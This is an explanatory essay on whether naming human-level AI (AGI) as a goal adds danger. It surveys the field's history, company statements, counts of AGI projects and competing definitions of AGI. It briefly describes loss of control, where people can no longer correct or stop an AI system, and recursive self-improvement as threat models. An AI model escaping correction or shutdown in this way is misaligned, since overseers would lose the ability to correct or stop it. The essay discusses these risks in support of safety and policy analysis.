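# Human-level AI as a stated goal, and whether the aim adds danger

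## The question, its history and the argument to be tested

Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Industry usually calls much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a fairly typical one, which is a system at least as intelligent as people across many different kinds of mental work. Superintelligence means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

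Several companies and some governments have announced that they mean to build machines with human-level intelligence. Can anyone reach that goal by aiming at it, and is aiming at it more dangerous than reaching it as a by-product of other research?

A stated goal is an aim that an organisation declares in public, for instance in a mission, charter, plan or law. It differs from a training objective, which is the quantity that a training procedure increases or decreases. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the objective may be only to reduce a model's error in predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of data. One company can run that procedure because it wants AGI and another because it wants a better search engine, so nobody could identify a company's goal from the training objective alone.

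General ability could also emerge as a by-product of work done for narrower purposes. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) thought this the likely course if governments failed to regulate. He expected gradual, messy improvements to blur the line between AGI and narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. If so, a laboratory could develop AGI without ever having stated it as a goal.

The danger considered here is mainly loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The main defence is alignment, the effort to make a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Everitt and colleagues explained why alignment matters more as systems improve. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so if two agents of very different intelligence have incompatible goals, the more intelligent one will usually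 get its way. They also described recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. That process might leave people little time to notice a mistake, though their review also lists several arguments that it would be slow or would soon hit limits.

### How the aim came, went and came back

The aim is as old as the field. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated August 31, 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked for money to hold a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The term "human-level" does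 not appear in the proposal. For the summer, they expected only "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose officers had doubts, gave $7,500, according to the National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

For about fifteen years many researchers took the large version of the goal seriously. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described the field's main early goal as programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon named one program the General Problem Solver. It first ran in 1957 and worked through a range of puzzles by imitating the steps a person would take. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), funded most American work on AI. At first, researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat that money as carrying almost no obligation to produce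 applications.

Until the 1970s, most AI research dealt with puzzles, games and tightly controlled laboratory settings, according to Nilsson (2013) in *Applications and Specializations*. It then moved towards problems of practical importance. One history, in Technology's Stories, connects ARPA's funding cuts of the early 1970s with promises that the pioneers could not keep. But *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. The aim of human-level AI seems to have lost its standing while the field kept growing.

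Narrower targets have also led to disputes. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisers proposed 1,000 words instead, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had settled the details of the test at the outset. Some of the agency's managers judged the programme a failure, and the agency dropped it. According to the National Academies Press, industry groups, including IBM's, kept working on the problem and made important contributions to later speech recognition. People disagreed about whether a machine had understood 1,000 words, and they are unlikely to find it easier to agree that a machine has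 matched a human being.

By 1995 Nilsson thought the field was about to return to general, humanlike competence, with the specialised programs as its tools. The people who then renamed the old aim were mostly outside the mainstream. Gubrud made the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he warned that military planners had not grasped what such a technology would mean. Few people noticed the phrase. Around 2002 the researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on ambitious AI projects. They had been using "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy other researchers because it implied that their AI was not real. His former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

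In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel wrote that the older label "strong AI" was unsuitable, partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds, and partly because it was rude to call other people's work "weak AI". He also acknowledged flaws in the term "AGI", writing that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

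The book came out in the mid-2000s, a workshop followed in 2006, and annual conferences began in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop had shown him how many AI researchers held such ambitions but kept quiet to protect their reputations. He also said that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators to his own projects. The term helped people who already shared the aim find each other and ask for funds.

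Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg's *From academia to industry* describes their vision as creating artificial agents with general intelligence. The stigma remained, and Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis at a conference that August, stalling mid-sentence before he could bring himself to say "AGI". A few years later, after Google had bought DeepMind, IBTimes UK reported Hassabis comparing the company to the Apollo programme, with a mission to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". OpenAI, founded in 2015, also took AGI as its purpose, and its 2018 charter describes AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. In a little over a decade, companies had begun presenting to investors an ambition that researchers used to hide from their colleagues.

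### The case against the goal

The argument that this aim adds danger has five premises.

1. Human-level intelligence is a definite enough target to work towards.
2. Adopting it as a goal makes such a system likelier, or brings it sooner.
3. Adopting it sets developers or states racing and lowers their caution.
4. Adopting it steers them towards systems that are harder to control.
5. The preparation for danger that the goal also brings does not make up for all this.

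If all five premises are true, naming human-level AI as the goal makes a dangerous outcome more likely. But some premises matter more to the argument than others, and people can dislike the goal without believing all five.

If human-level intelligence is not a definite target, nobody can design for it the way engineers design for a particular payload or range. The claim that setting the goal speeds up its achievement then loses its most natural support. It keeps some support, because even a vague aim can attract money and talent, which may produce more capable machines whether or not anyone can say when the work is finished.

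Suppose instead that the target is clear enough but adopting it doesn't affect whether or when such a machine arrives, because work on translation, search or programming tools would have produced the same advances. The goal could still do harm by changing how carefully developers test their systems or what kind of system they build. So the argument does not need the second premise, provided that human-level machines are coming by some route and either the third or the fourth premise is true. Conversely, an earlier arrival is worse only if the lost years would have gone into safety work, or into laws and institutions that take time to develop.

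In the third premise, a race is competition in which each developer or state gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. The premise fails if this competition would exist without the stated goal. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, also compete for ordinary customers, and armies compete for ordinary military advantage. If those rivalries explain the haste, giving up the word AGI would not slow anyone down. But the goal is partly responsible if declaring it makes being first look more valuable than it would in a competition to build a good product.

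How hard AGI would be to control depends heavily on whether it is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions of its own. Everitt and colleagues reported the researcher Eric Drexler's argument that it need not be. He argues that AI tools could do more and more of the work of developing AI, and that this increasingly automated research could exceed human ability without any component that plans to achieve a goal of its own. If Drexler is right, a developer can aim at general ability and still avoid some of the hazard. Everitt and colleagues also cited the opposing view of Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, who worried that the incentives to give specialised tools more general powers would be too strong to resist, especially among competing organisations.

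Either view can undermine the fourth premise, but their practical consequences differ. On Drexler's view, a company could keep the goal and choose a safer design. On the other view, the incentive to build agents comes from their usefulness, and it would be just as strong for a company that gave up the goal.

The conclusion fails without the fifth premise. Someone could grant that the target is clear, that naming it hastens the result, that it starts a race and that it favours designs that are hard to control, and still defend the goal because people who expect a dangerous machine prepare for it. Everitt and colleagues compared this to a city putting up earthquake-safe buildings even though the chance of an earthquake is fairly low. By 2018 they could list AGI safety research agendas from DeepMind and from a group led by OpenAI researchers. Both organisations had declared the goal, so the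 agendas give this defence some support. But they found that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in an agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, which covered security and robust decisions among other things, so some of the useful work does not need the goal to motivate it.

### Harm from a pursuit that fails

Rejecting the first or second premise does not show that the goal is harmless, because people can waste a great deal, and damage a field, pursuing something they never reach. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make this complaint most fully in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They oppose the goal largely because they think it is ill-defined, so they reject the premise with which the argument about danger begins. They argue that a shared word hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to do, and makes claims of progress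 hard to refute because it is unclear what anyone has claimed. They also argue that the goal favours the few companies that can afford enormous computations, and encourages developers to discount experts in fields such as medicine or finance in favour of models that are supposedly expert in everything. They would rather researchers pursued many specific goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in a position paper that talk of AGI aggravates problems in AI research. They draw on other people's studies and don't measure how much worse the goal itself makes those problems. One of their examples, chasing high scores on popular benchmarks, would presumably continue without talk of AGI.

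The early researchers did not build the general reasoner they wanted, but their attempt did produce useful techniques. While trying to represent reasoning on a computer, McCarthy developed the programming language LISP. According to the National Academies Press, LISP's methods, including automatic memory management, influenced widely used languages such as Java. It is impossible to say whether a narrower programme would have produced the same techniques.

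### Compared with what?

Disputes about the goal often run together three comparisons, and the answer to one need not be the answer to another.

The smallest comparison is between a single laboratory with the goal and the same laboratory without it, while everyone else carries on as before. Google once had two laboratories that came close to this. According to Google DeepMind, DeepMind started in 2010 to build general AI systems, whereas Google Brain started in 2011 to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products and services. DeepMind produced AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. Google Brain invented the transformer in 2017, the neural-network design that underlies almost all large language models. This is evidence against the idea that important steps towards generality need the goal. However, it is only one pair of laboratories, they had the same owner from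 2014, and inventing a design is different from deciding to spend billions on enlarging it.

The comparison can also be between a whole field with the goal and the same field without it. Racing belongs in this comparison because one laboratory cannot race by itself. A careful developer may reason that its rivals will build AGI regardless, and that the world is safer if a careful developer is among the leaders. Each developer could be right about its own case while together they make the situation worse. Evidence might come from comparing AI research before and after the 1970s, when most researchers stopped working directly on general intelligence. But computers, methods and budgets also changed over those years, so the effect of dropping the goal is hard to isolate.

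Another comparison is between the actual world and one in which nobody had ever declared the aim. Goertzel conceded to Muehlhauser that he couldn't assess how much his own campaign had mattered, because no one knows how the field would have developed without it, but his best guess was that it had mattered seriously. His other recollections suggest a slightly smaller effect. If many researchers already wanted to work on general intelligence and were only ashamed to admit it, somebody else might well have rallied them a few years later, and Gubrud had already used the name.

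This last comparison helps more with assigning blame than with setting policy. If a company deleted AGI from its charter tomorrow, the world would not return to its state before 2010, because the investors, trained researchers and rivals would still be there.

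## What counts as stating the goal, and who states it

People who say that a company is aiming at human-level AI may mean that it has announced the aim in a charter or elsewhere, that it spends money on it, that it has specified the kind of system it wants, or that its training procedure optimises for it. A company can do any one of these without the others. OpenAI is a useful example because it has published something about all four.

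### One company, four kinds of aim

Public declarations of the goal are the easiest to find. In its charter, OpenAI promised to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) presented this as a new mission for an organisation that had set out to determine how AI could best serve humanity. But OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build such a system, so it could succeed without building AGI itself.

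OpenAI made the goal part of its fundraising in 2019, when Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure, OpenAI LP, in *The OpenAI Mission*. The structure was meant partly to raise more capital for building safe AGI. That ties at least some of the budget to the goal, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. In 2024, *Our vision for the future of AGI* gave AGI as OpenAI's mission but described the company's research simply as generative models and how to align them with human values. It listed a platform offering the company's latest models under products. A large model can serve both the product and the mission. Its cost is hard to divide between them, and a company that only wanted the product might have paid for much of it anyway.

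OpenAI has described the system it wants in several ways. The charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated" instead of "highly autonomous". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* drops both autonomy and economic value, and describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". These differences could matter to a designer. A machine that answered every question better than any expert, but did nothing until asked, might be generally smarter than humans and still not meet the charter's description.

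None of this language appears in the pretraining objective, which is only to predict text. A common measure of how well a model does this is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower one. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds at which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. But developers with quite different goals all try to lower perplexity.

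Later stages of training have other objectives. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a 2023 project called RLSlow, which convinced the company's researchers that they could scale up the training of reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps). The night they became convinced, he and a colleague thought less about products or benchmarks than about the prospect of seeing machines smarter than themselves. They clearly had the goal in mind, but the training procedure would have worked the same way for researchers who didn't.

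Of these four kinds of aim, only the public declaration is a stated goal. If spending on large models were enough, nearly every developer of such models would have the goal, and there would be no way to tell what difference declaring it makes. A declaration also reaches rivals, investors and governments, who may react to it even if the company's engineers do not. The drawback is that a company can declare anything, so evidence is needed to show whether a declaration changes its spending or designs.

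### Two counts of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has twice tried to find every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, with a presence in 37 countries. The 2020 team also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They concluded that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from a more thorough search.

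They counted a project if it identified itself as AGI work, or if it was doing research to build AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also needed some visible update between 2018 and 2020, such as a publication or a change to its website. A group that had disbanded in 2019 still counted.

The rule was stricter for deep learning, the method behind today's large language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there was too much of this work to assess project by project and it would have dominated the results. The list included DeepMind and OpenAI but not Google Brain, which had invented the transformer three years earlier but was left out because it focused on narrow AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that the picture would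 look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning.

Of the 72 projects in 2020, 39 were at least partly in private corporations, 15 were at least partly in academic institutions, and only three were in government. Fitzgerald and colleagues also added projects that the first survey had missed, which brought the 2017 figures to 32 in private corporations and 21 in academia. By 2020, then, there were seven more corporate projects and six fewer academic ones. The original 2017 list had only 11 corporate projects and 20 academic ones, so comparing it with the 2020 list could wrongly suggest that companies had overtaken universities in those three years.

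Both surveys also recorded why projects wanted to build AGI. In 2020, 38 projects said they meant to benefit humanity and 26 gave intellectual goals, such as advancing knowledge. Some gave both. As in 2017, the answers depended heavily on the type of institution. Humanitarian goals were stated by 26 of the 45 corporate projects, and intellectual goals by 12 of the 15 academic ones.

Only three projects listed profit as a goal, even though 45 belonged to for-profit corporations. Three corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded explicit statements rather than inferring motives from context, so they warned that more projects might be seeking profit than said so. These figures are best read as a record of what organisations were willing to publish about themselves.

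The 2020 team found 18 projects with dedicated work on making AGI safe, 12 that acknowledged the issue without such work, and four that dismissed it. The other 38 had published too little to classify, though some may have been working on safety in private. Baum had found corporate projects more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. In the 2020 data, the gap is modest if projects that only acknowledged the issue are included, with 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects (45%) engaging with safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). With so few academic projects, reclassifying one would change their figure by about eight points.

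Having dedicated safety work was also a fairly weak requirement. DeepMind and OpenAI were already collaborating on AGI safety research in 2020. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) reported no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for ensuring control or alignment of AGI, and no public quantitative safety plan from OpenAI. By then, both companies had published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities.

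A simple count gives every project the same weight, but the smallest seemed to be one person's hobby, while the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff. Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues treated a computer emulation of a brain as a type of AGI, but someone who counted only projects that publicly declared human-level AI as a goal might leave out the two in Lausanne.

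Fitzgerald and colleagues also acknowledged that they used only public information, searched mainly in English, and had to make many judgements about how to classify projects. They found six projects that had been active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and suggested that about the same number might be hidden in 2020. A secret military programme would not appear in their count. They therefore called their count of 72 projects a lower bound.

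Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The team collected most of its data between June and September 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the survey does not count organisations that adopted the goal after language models became a large business. Later work covers parts of the field. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to studies that used the public claims of China-affiliated scientists to identify those pursuing general-purpose AI.

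### What the companies say

According to Keep the Future Human, a website about the dangers of AGI, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have explicitly said they intend to build it. The site also reports that Hassabis has said Google's agreement to buy DeepMind included pursuing research into general AI. If so, the goal was part of the terms of the purchase as well as a public ambition.

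Company leaders also forecast AGI without quite promising to build it. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, collects such forecasts from Hassabis, Altman and Amodei, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecast is weaker evidence of a goal than a plan is, since people can predict a machine they don't intend to build. It is still some evidence when the forecaster runs a company that trains some of the most capable models.

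The evidence about Meta and Microsoft is second-hand. *If the artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a dream*, a post on a programmers' forum, quotes a January 2024 report in The Verge that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to build AGI. *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, in Outlook Business, describes Microsoft's launch of a superintelligence team led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind.

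| Company | Date | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2018 | Will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 30 November 2026 | Finds it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wants limits on superintelligence | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Hassabis: AGI is "probably three to five years away" | *Expert Survey* |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Amodei: "rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers"; prefers the term "powerful AI" | *Expert Survey*; Keep the Future Human |
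| Meta | January 2024 | Zuckerberg wants to build AGI, with no timeline or exact definition | *If the artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a dream* |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Launches a "humanist superintelligence" team | Outlook Business |

OpenAI's recent statements are harder to interpret than its charter because they attach conditions to its goal without withdrawing it. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports a 2026 note in which Altman and Pachocki reaffirmed the company's commitment to AGI, provided that it benefits all of humanity. In the November statement, which is mainly about superintelligence, OpenAI said it would rather never build such a system than surrender human control over the future. In his accompanying post, quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman allowed the limits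 to rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grow.

### Hard cases

Meta's language changed while much of its research may have stayed the same. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues counted one AGI project, CommAI, in the AI research division of what was then Facebook. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) defined AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, and mentioned Microsoft and Meta as other companies doing similar research. Eight months later, in January 2024, Zuckerberg declared the goal himself. Judged by public declarations, the company acquired the goal then, whatever its researchers had been doing before.

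When he declared the goal, Zuckerberg also moved Meta's AI research group into the same part of the company as the team building generative AI products. That is some evidence that he was serious about the goal, but it also brought the research closer to ordinary commercial work. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the new goal or the demand for products had more influence on what the researchers did next.

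A company that switches from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence is still aiming for human-level AI or beyond, since a superintelligent machine would surpass the human level. Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" therefore counts as stating that goal, unless the company means something much narrower.

Anthropic is harder to classify because Amodei dislikes the term AGI. Keep the Future Human lists the company among those that have explicitly stated the intention to build AGI, but then notes that Amodei "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it". He uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that, according to the site, many people would consider equivalent to AGI. *Expert Survey* quotes him on the lack of compelling reasons why "this" will not happen in the next few years, but had to add "[AGI]" to clarify what "this" meant.

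A company that avoids the word should still count as stating the goal if it describes the same machine and says it means to build it. Amodei's remarks clearly describe that machine, but they are forecasts, so it is less certain that they state an intention to build it. Anthropic trains frontier models, so it is reasonable to infer that it is working towards what its chief executive predicts, but that inference relies on the company's work as well as its words. Anthropic is therefore a borderline case of a company stating the goal, though it is much more clearly building the systems in question.

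Other companies had not stated this goal. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology corporations, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none. If such a company built a general system while improving its products, it would have taken the by-product route, even if its models and training methods closely resembled OpenAI's.

Companies may also adopt the word because it attracts money or attention. Besides their 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 that described themselves as working on AGI or something related but showed little or no sign of doing so. They suggested that some might be using the terms to draw attention, for instance in search results, and that AGI had perhaps become "a valuable brand". Counting projects by their declarations alone would include these 39 and increase the total by more than half.

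The sums are larger now. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up named for its ambition, raised $650 million, and that investors are betting that self-improving AI is the route to human-like intelligence or better. Claims about AGI can help established companies too. In January 2025, while OpenAI's staff were promoting new reasoning models, Altman wrote that the company knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Fortune (2025) reported that some enthusiasts took employees' teasers as a sign that OpenAI had already built AGI.

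Founders may believe what they tell investors, even when they have a financial motive for saying it. Even an insincere declaration counts as a stated goal, because rivals and investors can respond to it without knowing what the founders privately think. But it is poor evidence of what a company will build. The company's spending and research are better evidence.

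## Whether human-level intelligence is a definite enough target

If human-level intelligence is as definite a target as an aircraft's payload or range, a laboratory should be able to use a definition of it to decide what to build next and when to stop. The published definitions differ in how useful they are for this, and laboratories that followed them would build quite different machines.

### What each definition would have a laboratory build

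In Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A laboratory aiming at this would build a machine that converses convincingly, and the machine would have to hide some of its abilities. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong. The game sets a target of sorts, but whether a machine meets it depends on who asks the questions and for how long.

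In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test, in which programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. This measure is easy to understand, but somebody has to decide how finely to divide up jobs and what counts as acceptable. A laboratory could also raise the fraction by building a thousand specialised programs. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do a job, but his test doesn't require them.

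OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", so well-paid work matters more than it does in Nilsson's test. A laboratory following the charter might start with programming or finance and neglect unpaid care. The target may also move as machines approach it. If machines make accountancy cheap, its share of the economy shrinks, and more of the economy's value lies in work that machines still do badly.

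OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a much more exact definition, according to a report that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite in their 2025 position paper. Under it, OpenAI will have achieved AGI only when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. But Hendrycks, Song and colleagues point out in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. An accountant could check whether a company had met the profit target, but the company might meet it without building anything like a human mind.

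Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most mathematical definition in 2007. It scores an agent on how well it does across a vast range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

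A laboratory that took this literally would build an agent that learns from reward in almost any setting. But no general method exists for computing K(μ), so nobody can calculate the agent's exact score. The formula also doesn't specify a human score, so even a laboratory that could score its agent would need to know how a person scores before calling the agent human-level.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by percentile rather than setting a single threshold. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A laboratory could use these grades to describe roughly how far its systems had progressed, but someone would first have to choose the tasks.

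Whether the target includes physical tasks affects what a laboratory has to build. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note that Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels without explaining why. A test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. A laboratory would need a robot to pass Wozniak's test, but could move up Morris and colleagues' levels without one.

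### A profile of human abilities

Most of these definitions are based on what a system can do. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguished tasks, which can serve as measuring instruments, from abilities, which psychologists infer from performance on many tasks. It also asked whether researchers were ready to evaluate machines by ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues attempted this in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of work on test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an overall AGI score. They scored two OpenAI models:

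| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

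Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, so a laboratory using this profile would know to work on memory next. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that developers instead compensate with long context windows, which let a model take in a huge amount of text at once. They consider this inefficient and unsuitable for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A company that only wanted a good product might still find long context windows sufficient.

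The total score is less useful than the scores for each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all. They also acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that different people might grade the same model differently. A score of 100% would require mastering every ability tested, so this "human level" is above most humans. The test also excludes some human abilities, such as smell, touch and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) refers to a list of 16 broad abilities from the same psychological tradition that includes all three.

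Newer models would presumably score higher than GPT-5. But that paper, from November 2026, still took its machine scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

Hendrycks and colleagues also separate AGI from what they call replacement AI, which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could score 100% on their AGI profile but fail Nilsson's test because it couldn't replace the workforce.

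### Six traps

In their position paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that better definitions would make AGI a sound goal. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, interviewed three members of a team that describes a trap it calls the illusion of consensus, where people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Hendrix brought up SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, who had promised Donald Trump at the White House that AGI would arrive within Trump's term. Margaret Mitchell, one of the three, wondered what people thought Son was talking about. The team doesn't object to contested words like privacy and fairness, because researchers know that they disagree about what those words mean.

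A vague goal also makes experiments hard to judge, a problem Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call supercharging bad science. They criticise researchers who saw evidence of "imagination" in a model because it could link particular objects with a wider visual scene. Researchers who make such claims use an everyday word without checking that the model has anything like the human faculty. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers often explore without a clear hypothesis and then present their findings as if they had set out to test one.

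Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about what people value as purely technical. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which measures how well an agent collects reward across many environments. The mathematics may look impartial, but somebody had to decide that this was worth measuring.

In a goal lottery, money, fashion or luck determines what researchers pursue. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's emphasis on economic value as an example. They also say that researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that proved mistaken, while industry invested heavily in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). That is a good example of a field backing the wrong method, but it is hard to see how talk of AGI caused the mistake.

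Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The position paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it handles and its performance on tasks that were not in its training. It also argues that a system advertised as working in any environment is hard to test, because engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions and such a system has no standard conditions.

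Normalized exclusion means leaving out people whose knowledge or needs should help shape the goal. One example is image-recognition software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after people first identified it. Mitchell told Hendrix that she had worked at a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people. She thinks the pursuit of AGI pushes that kind of work aside.

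Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem they describe under bad science exists independently of AGI, although he thinks the term's vagueness makes them much worse. The traps are better evidence that the target is vague than that naming it as a goal causes the problems.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set highly specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and involve more people in choosing the goals, including users, data annotators and experts from other fields. In practice, this might mean dividing computing power more evenly among projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

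They consider the opposing view that AGI is a good goal with poor definitions, so researchers should write better ones. They credit Morris and colleagues with some progress on this and admit that they can't rule out more, but give three reasons for dropping the goal anyway. First, people who favour it usually want a single unifying aim, which conflicts with having many specific ones. Second, the term has acquired so much cultural significance that even a careful definition may not restrain the hype. Third, if the field needs a single aim, they would prefer supporting and benefiting human beings.

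The worry about hype is hard to answer, because newspapers will print a total score and leave out the scores for each ability. But Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities are already fairly specific goals grouped under one heading. Benefiting human beings is an even vaguer aim than AGI, which is awkward for a paper whose first recommendation is to be specific.

### Flight without feathers

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that passing for human was not a sensible goal for AI and that pursuing it was harming the field. In *On Computational Wings* (1998), they compared this pursuit to early attempts at flight. People spent centuries trying to copy birds, with little success. Inventors built working fixed-wing aircraft once they studied lift, power and control directly.

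The comparison is a good objection to Turing's test, which can reward a machine for making human mistakes, but a weaker one to definitions based on results. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, whether or not it thinks as people do, and a machine could pass Nilsson's test using methods unlike anything in a human brain. These definitions use people only as a standard of measurement, much as horsepower rates an engine against a horse without requiring it to work like one. Hendrycks and colleagues' profile is more vulnerable, because it assumes that categories developed to describe people also suit the abilities of a machine.

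Aviators could also tell that a machine was flying without comparing it to a bird, because anyone could see whether it had left the ground. AI researchers have no equally simple way to recognise general intelligence without comparing a system to people. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence without reference to humans, but nobody can calculate the measure they proposed.

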